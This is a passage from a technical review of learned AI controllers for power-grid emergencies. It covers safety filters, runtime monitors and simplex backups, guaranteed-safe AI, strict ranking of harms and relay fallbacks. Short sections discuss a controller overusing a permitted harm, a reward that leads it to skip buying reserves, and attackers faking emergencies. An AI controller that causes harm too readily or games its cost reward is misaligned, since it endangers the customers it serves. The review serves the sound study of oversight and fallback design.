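In the simplest version, the filter requires dh/dt ≥ −γh, where γ is a positive constant. This lets h shrink more slowly the closer it gets to zero, so the frequency can approach the limit but not cross it. The filter then looks for the command u closest to the one the ordinary controller proposed, u₀:

minimise |u − u₀|² + κξ², subject to A + B · u ≥ c − ξ

A, B and c describe how the grid will respond, and u must stay within what the equipment can do. The slack ξ, which is zero or positive, measures how far the filter relaxes the requirement. If no command can fully meet the requirement, the filter allows a small violation of the limit.

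The weight κ sets the penalty for doing so. In the simplest case, with one requirement and a control that acts one for one, the filter leaves 1/(1 + κ) of the problem uncorrected (10% when κ = 9), even if the equipment could correct all of it.

Albustami and colleagues simulated this filter adjusting generators' voltage and power settings. After a generator failed on a four-generator network, the frequency moved about 0.66 Hz from normal without the filter and 0.62 Hz with it, exceeding the 0.5 Hz limit in both cases. On the 39-node network, they raised demand by 20% over two seconds. Without the filter, the simulated grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds. With it, the grid lasted the full 3.8 seconds, although the lowest monitored voltage fell to about 91% of normal, below the 95% limit. The filter kept the grid running at the expense of the voltage limit, much as load shedding does by disconnecting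 some customers.

This filter cannot cut load. Adding load to its controls would give it more room to act, but would also create an order of disconnection. In the earlier three-district example, with a very high κ, the rule of staying close to the original command would cut about 19 MW from the hospital district, 17 MW from the suburb and 11 MW from the industrial estate. The squared term spreads the cut across the districts, but the hospital district still takes the largest share.

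### What the safety proofs assume

Albustami and colleagues prove that the grid stays within a limit if, at every moment, the filter applies a permitted command that satisfies the barrier condition. But in a severe power shortage, there may be no such command.

A test can show whether the equipment is able to keep the grid within a limit. In simplified form, it compares the correction needed with the most the equipment can deliver. If holding the frequency takes 100 MW of extra power and the generators can add only 60 MW, the test fails by 40 MW. An operator could then see that the limit will not hold unless something else, such as load shedding, covers the shortfall.

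The test checks each limit separately. Suppose a device can supply or absorb up to 50 MVAr of reactive power. One town's low voltage requires it to supply at least 30 MVAr, and a nearby substation's high voltage requires it to absorb at least 20 MVAr. Each limit passes the test, but no setting satisfies both.

Albustami and colleagues try to prove safety, rather than assume it, by calculating an envelope that contains every state the grid could reach and checking that the whole envelope lies within the limits. So far this has worked in two cases, over horizons of 1.5 and 2.5 seconds. Demand rose by only 2% in both, a disturbance too mild to need load shedding. When they tried to prepare the calculation for the 140-node network that Shamseldein used, it did not finish in a practical time.

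Two other controllers from 2026 make similar assumptions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, trained a battery controller with a filter that moves each unstable command to a nearby stable one. In simulation, the largest frequency deviation was 0.73 Hz without the battery, 0.40 Hz with an unfiltered controller and 0.44 Hz with the filter. The filter starts its search from a stored operating point known to be stable and returns that point if it finds nothing closer, so the method assumes that a stable point is available. A neural network classifies points as stable or unstable. Its accuracy on validation data was 99.64%, short of the "100%" stability that Liu and colleagues claim. They also tested the controller in a laboratory with a real converter connected to a grid simulator,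 the only hardware test among these five controllers.

In *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to copy an optimisation program that calculates how wind turbines should support frequency. On a simulated 33-node microgrid, the network held the frequency near the 59.5 Hz limit after a 0.75 MW disturbance that would otherwise have lowered it to 59.35 Hz. The training constraints guarantee that a simplified model of the grid settles, but not that the frequency stays within the limit, and some runs slightly broke it. If a disturbance is too large for the turbines, the optimisation program has no solution, so the network has no examples of these emergencies to learn from.

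### What runs in control rooms

Very little of this research is used on working grids. Shamseldein describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms as "virtually non-existent", and Malik gives strict safety requirements as one reason. These are researchers' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a survey of operators would be, and they do not cover every kind of AI. Operators do use machine learning to forecast demand and renewable output, but these forecasts do not themselves operate equipment such as circuit breakers.

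None of the five papers from 2026 identifies a grid on which a learned controller may disconnect customers without human approval. The controllers developed in these papers adjust generators, batteries, wind turbines or lines, and have no command for shedding load, even in simulation.

Existing rules would make it hard to introduce an AI controller that could disconnect customers automatically. European law requires relays to be ready to cut prescribed amounts of load at set frequencies, so an AI controller could supplement those relays but not replace them. In North America, a controller that detected a dangerous condition and automatically disconnected customers would probably count as a remedial action scheme and have to go through the PRC-012-2 review.

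Relays already cut off customers without anyone approving each disconnection. They differ from AI controllers in that people approved each relay's rule in advance and can say exactly when the relay will operate.

### Learned control against fixed relays

The first argument for learned control is speed. Shamseldein's controller proposes and checks an action in about 10 milliseconds. But Shamseldein notes that control-room measurements typically arrive only every two to four seconds, and a grid that has lost 10% of its generation may be close to collapse by then. A central controller using those measurements would be far faster than an operator but slower than a relay. It would be most useful in emergencies that develop over minutes, as in Texas, where operators ordered too little load shedding while power stations kept failing.

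A better argument for AI controllers is that grids change faster than people can update protection settings. Statnett's staff already have to keep adjusting its protection schemes. A relay with fixed settings may disconnect a feeder with many solar panels at noon, which barely helps the grid, while a controller that receives current measurements could choose another feeder. Kamal and colleagues found that a neural network could reproduce the right response to disturbances of different sizes, but a simple linear rule could not.

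Learned controllers may also help before an emergency starts. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) describes one such controller, which aims to keep lines within their limits and reduce oscillations. A mistake at this stage would usually do less harm than a mistaken disconnection, and operators might have time to correct it.

Fixed relays are much easier to test than AI controllers. An engineer can feed a relay a falling frequency and check that it trips at 49.0 Hz within 150 milliseconds. Shamseldein's controller receives about 700 measurements. Even if each could take only two values, there would be more than 10²¹⁰ combinations, so no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. A filter helps because engineers can test it more thoroughly than the policy, but only with the dangers it checks for.

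Relays also fail independently. If 500 relays each have a 1% chance of failing, the scheme will usually fail to shed about 1% of the load it should. A single controller with the same chance of failing has the same average shortfall, but one time in a hundred it would shed no load at all. Relays do share design mistakes, however. In Spain, they spread the overvoltage even though they worked as specified.

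For now, it is sensible to let a learned controller act first and keep the relays as a backup, with their own measurements and settings. The relays also need enough connected load to shed. In Texas, some utilities met ERCOT's orders by cutting feeders that the relays depended on, and a learned controller could do the same unless its designers prevent it from disconnecting those feeders.

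## What grid practice suggests for AI without a harmless default

Grid engineers plan for emergencies in which every available action harms someone. Much research on safe AI assumes an easier case, in which a safe action exists and the controller has to find it.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of methods that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how an AI system's outputs affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. This evidence might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

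For a grid controller, the world model might be the swing equation and the power-flow equations. The specification might require the frequency to stay above 49 Hz, and the verifier would have to show that no command the controller can send would break that limit.

Such a guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01% and one step a second, this lower limit falls to about 70% after an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the AI while it runs and disabling it if observations contradict the model.

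Disabling the AI can also be dangerous, for example while it is driving a car. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to "a safe state". In their self-driving example, the backup has to meet a narrower specification than the main controller does, and its world model relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on these methods. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for ARIA's programme as of May 2026, describes certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup together. It lists grid balancing as a possible use, although the programme is starting with cybersecurity. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* project is adapting ARIA's approach to flexible devices at the edge of the grid.

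One of Ammann's example specifications limits the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", which would work poorly in a grid emergency. If doing nothing would almost certainly black out 3,000 MW of load, a controller that cut 2,900 MW could still meet the specification. A better one would compare each action with the least harmful action available, although that is harder to calculate.

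### The simplex architecture

The idea of a trusted backup is older than today's AI. In the simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one that nobody can fully verify. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists three components: the high-performance controller, the safe controller and a monitor that selects which controller is active.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains that the monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts all others. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. It has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

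Sha wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite every fault on a stated list. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that, besides an alarm, the system needs a backup and a condition for switching to it.

The design is attractive for AI because developers could retrain or replace the complex controller without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems does not provide this benefit.

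A learned grid controller backed by under-frequency relays would closely resemble a simplex system like the 777's. But the 777's secondary controller is meant to keep everyone on board safe, while the relays protect the grid by cutting off power to some customers.

### The assumption that a safe action exists

Safety filters and simplex backups usually rely on a property called control invariance, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines. Let S be a set of permitted states, U the set of actions the equipment can take, and f(x, u) the state that follows when the controller takes action u in state x. The assumption is:

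for every x in S, there is some u in U such that f(x, u) is also in S

A controller that starts in S can then stay there indefinitely. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the term "viability kernel" for the largest such set within the limits. If the system is outside the kernel, no sequence of actions can keep it safe forever, even if it has not yet broken any limit.

A grid deficit can push the system out of this set instantly. Suppose the limits require a frequency of at least 49 Hz and power for every customer. A 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 s loses 10% of its generation and has fast reserves of 4%. Just after the loss, the frequency is still 50 Hz and everyone has power, so the grid is within both limits. Even using all the reserves leaves a 6% deficit, so the frequency falls at 0.06 × 50 / 8 = 0.375 Hz per second and reaches 49 Hz in under three seconds.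 The controller has to either disconnect some customers or let the frequency drop below 49 Hz.

A more capable AI would not solve this. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that no policy can guarantee permanent safety from outside the largest invariant safe set. The N-1 criterion keeps the grid inside such a set for the failures operators have listed, but larger failures can push it out.

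Load shedding restores the assumption by changing what counts as safe. Engineers stop requiring that every customer has power and allow the controller to disconnect some of them. A controller that can shed up to 45% of load and use a 4% reserve can cover any deficit of up to 49% if it acts in time. A proof based on these limits would cover the frequency but not the people left without power. Anyone who claims that a grid controller is guaranteed safe should therefore say whether the specification includes keeping customers connected.

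### Controllers that look for the least harm

Some filters still allow an action when no safe one exists. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares two rules for shields, which are filters that block risky actions. With an absolute threshold of 0.6, a shield allows only actions with at least a 60% chance of avoiding an unsafe state, so it blocks everything if the best action has a 50% chance. With a relative threshold of 0.6, it allows any action whose chance is at least 60% of the best action's. The best action always passes, but in this example an action with only a 30% chance would pass too.

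In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) propose that if a controller can avoid all harm, it should perform its task as well as it can without causing any. Otherwise, it should ignore the task and minimise the peak harm. They trained a humanoid robot to keep out of an area representing a person. In simulation, it stayed out after a push in 85% of trials, compared with 22% for a controller without a filter. When it could not both keep its balance and stay clear of the area, it learned to fall away from the person.

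The result depended on the penalty for harm. In a simpler test, halving the maximum penalty barely changed how often the controller stayed safe, but quartering it cut that rate from 100% to 0.01%. Zhang and colleagues give no formal guarantee for the trained controller.

They also chose whose harm counted, classifying entry into the person's space as unsafe but falling over as safe. A grid controller would need a similar choice. Peak harm would be a poor measure, because a controller that minimised it would cut 10% of load for two days rather than 11% for an hour.

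### A ranked problem

Grid practice suggests ranking the harms in three levels: first prevent a collapse, then protect the listed customers, then minimise the remaining harm. Mathematically, the controller would choose the action that minimises these three quantities in strict order:

1. V₁ = max(0, p − p*)
2. V₂ = protected load cut, in MW
3. V₃ = Σ cᵢ · Pᵢ · hᵢ

Here p is the probability of collapse and p* is the highest probability the designers will accept. V₃ is the cost of the ordinary outages, calculated from the cost per kWh, demand and hours for each feeder. The controller compares actions on V₂ only if they tie on V₁, and on V₃ only if they tie on both V₁ and V₂.

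Engineers call this lexicographic optimisation, after the way a dictionary orders words. *ASTOR* (2026) explains that a gain at a lower level can never make up for a loss at a higher one. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) shows that a ranked method of combining limits always leaves at least one option, even when the limits conflict. The method therefore still gives an answer when every action breaks a limit, whereas some filters give none.

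The usual alternative is a weighted penalty, which multiplies each harm by a weight and adds the results. The table shows an invented emergency with four possible plans. The penalty counts a collapse as $100 million and each megawatt of protected load shed as $0.3 million.

| Plan | Chance of collapse | Protected load cut | Other harm | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 0 | 0 | $60m |
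| Cut nearby feeders, including a hospital's | 1% | 2 MW | $0.5m | $2.1m |
| Cut distant feeders | 1% | 0 | $1.5m | $2.5m |
| Cut three times as many distant feeders | 0.9% | 0 | $4.5m | $5.4m |

Using the weighted penalty results in cutting off the hospital. Strict ranking with p* set at 1% spares the hospital and cuts off the distant feeders. If p* were zero, strict ranking would select the last plan, which triples the ordinary harm to reduce the risk of collapse by 0.1 percentage points.

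The weighted penalty also spares the hospital if the weight on protected load is above $0.5 million per megawatt. But if cutting the distant feeders did $4 million of harm, the weight would have to exceed $1.75 million per megawatt. Designers therefore cannot be sure that weights chosen for one emergency will preserve the order in another. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) works out when a weighted sum gives the same answer as strict ranking for a class of control problems.

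*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that weighting is the most common way to set priorities in robot motion planning. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) compares the methods on an agent that has to reach a target near an unsafe area. With a penalty, or a limit that tolerates some risk, the agent cuts through part of the area to save time, while with strict ranking it goes around. A p* of 1% is also a limit that tolerates some risk, which is hard to avoid on a grid because no plan brings the risk of collapse to zero.

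Strict ranking has a weakness too, because it accepts any amount of ordinary harm to spare a listed customer. If the hospital's generator works, $1 million of extra harm is a lot to accept just to keep the hospital on the grid. The protected list therefore has to be short. Britain limits its list by usually requiring a site to show that it cannot rely on its own generator.

Strictly ranking the three levels seems better for a grid, with costs compared only within the last level. A regulator can check a short ranking much more easily than a set of weights. This judgement is based on the example and on how grid operators already work, since none of these papers tests the three-level ranking on a power grid.

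### Design features from the grid record

An accountable body should decide beforehand which harms to accept first, since a sudden shortage leaves no time to choose. Setting the rules early is not enough, as Britain's former ban on protecting hospitals from sudden cuts shows. The body should also publish its reasons, as California's regulator does.

Dalrymple and colleagues support this feature directly. They want specifications to encode society's criteria for risk, ideally set by collective deliberation, and they argue that written specifications make democratic oversight easier. Ammann treats how to collect and combine affected people's preferences as an open problem. Training can also produce an order that nobody intended, so it seems safer to enforce the chosen order outside the learned controller, in a filter or the relays.

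The grid record suggests that triggers should use local measurements where possible. Relays acting on their own measurements kept western Europe's grid running in 2006, while the failure of a central alarm system left Ohio's operators unaware of their emergency in 2003. The Iberian blackout shows that a local trigger can still be too narrow. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends reporting a backup's sensor dependencies and maximum delay, which would reveal whether the backup shares a weak point with the AI.

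The backup should be independent of the main controller. A second copy of the same AI would add little protection, because it would probably make the same mistakes. *GURU* (2026) cites nuclear power, where the main concern about shared failures is software faults common to identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs.

A backup also needs its own resources, which some Texas utilities used up in 2021 when they disconnected feeders that the relays were meant to cut. If relays cover 30% of load and an AI controller has already disconnected a third of that, the relays have only 20 percentage points left to cut, which is too little for a 25% deficit. The monitor should therefore block any action that would leave the relays with too little load to cut. This requirement is an inference, but it fits Sha's principle that the main controller should stay within the range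 its backup can handle.

Regular tests should cover the whole plan as well as its components, since the schemes in San Diego and Spain worked as specified but did not prevent blackouts. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in several countries, recommends testing an AI system away from live equipment first, then on more realistic set-ups with real hardware. For a grid, those tests should include the handover to the relays, and engineers should repeat them when the AI or the grid changes substantially. The fixed six-year interval for most North American protection schemes would be too long for a controller that developers retrain every few months.

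Designers should also state which failures the fallback covers. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) shows why with a simulated vehicle that can stop or swerve. Each manoeuvre is safe from only some starting states, so a controller that can choose among several covers more states than one with a single fallback. Similarly, under-frequency relays cover a shortage of generation but not an overvoltage. ENTSO-E endorses the European plan only for imbalances of up to about 5%, and an AI controller should come with a comparable figure. In control research, Sha also ties a backup's guarantee to a stated list of faults.

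Most of the grid evidence comes from investigations of blackouts and near misses. These investigations are good for identifying missing safeguards but much less useful for estimating how often safeguards work when present. The evidence therefore strongly supports these features as engineering advice, but it doesn't show how much each would reduce the risk.

### How far the analogy goes

In a severe shortage, an AI controller on a power grid has no harmless fallback, but it does have a least harmful one, which is to hand control to existing relays. CISA recommends having a way to return to traditional automation or manual control, and setting thresholds for when to do so. It also advises limiting AI's active control without a human in the loop, and warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

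Manual control works as a fallback only in slow emergencies, and only if operators keep their skills. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning that could help operators by giving them real-time information and recommendations.

Grids have two further advantages. The first is that frequency clearly signals a shortage, and measuring it doesn't require judging anyone's intentions. In other domains, designers may struggle to define the harm at all. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases.

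The second advantage is that operators can usually reconnect customers, as they did in Britain in 2019. An outage can still do permanent harm, as the deaths in Texas show, but when a relay cuts off a street by mistake, an operator can usually restore power. Designers have less room for a fallback that is sometimes wrong in domains where its mistakes can't be reversed, such as when a robot falls on someone.

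The scope of the fallback also matters. A relay can only open a circuit breaker, so engineers can calculate the most load it can disconnect. A general-purpose AI agent with permission to take "the least harmful action" would have no such limit, and the grid record contains no evidence that such permission would be safe.

Many systems have a nearly harmless default. Sha describes a pump that gives patients pain relief when they press a button. Refusing a dose may leave the patient in pain, but that is usually much better than a fatal overdose. The case for permitting some harm applies only where refusing or stopping would cause serious harm, and designers should have to show this before relying on that argument.

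### Overuse and abuse of a permitted harm

Once designers permit a harm, a controller may cause it too readily, in part because of false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one of every 10,000 checks, and a detector catches all of them but also gives a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary checks. About ten of every eleven alarms would then be false, so most of the disconnections the detector triggered would be unnecessary, even though it is right in about 99.9% of checks.

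Cost is another cause. Suppose 100 MW of reserve costs $1,000 an hour, and each hour there is a 0.1% chance that it will be needed to avoid shedding 100 MWh. If the controller's reward counts lost load at $5,000 per MWh, going without the reserve has an expected cost of $500 an hour, so the controller wouldn't buy it. At the Texas average of $36,000 per MWh, the expected cost is $3,600 and the reserve is worth buying. Grid companies face the same temptation when a protection scheme lets them use up spare line capacity, as in Tasmania.

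Attackers could also fake an emergency to trigger the fallback, and a fallback that cuts off thousands of homes would be an attractive target. Dalrymple and colleagues expect people to try to break AI systems' safety measures, and CISA warns that adding AI to industrial equipment can give attackers new ways in.

Grid operators use reserves and voluntary cuts first, so load shedding is not the easiest early option. A separate device triggers the fallback, so the main controller cannot declare an emergency itself, although it could still cause one by running the grid with too little reserve. The controller's specification should therefore also cover normal operation, including a minimum reserve. Hundreds of relays that each measure frequency locally are harder to fool than one central controller, unless an attacker can change the grid's actual frequency or the relays' settings. Reviews after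 each event, which North American rules already require for special protection schemes, can reveal overuse.

Leaving out the fallback would not remove the harm either. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) points out that a filter cannot halt the world while it checks an action. If the designers have not chosen what happens when every option is bad, the software will follow its default, which on a grid may be to do nothing while the frequency falls.

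These replies are fairly convincing for a grid because the trigger is a physical measurement and the action has a fixed size. They are much weaker where an AI system has to judge whether there is an emergency. There, it would be wiser to limit the fallback to actions that people can quickly undo, and to require human approval for anything else whenever there is time to get it.
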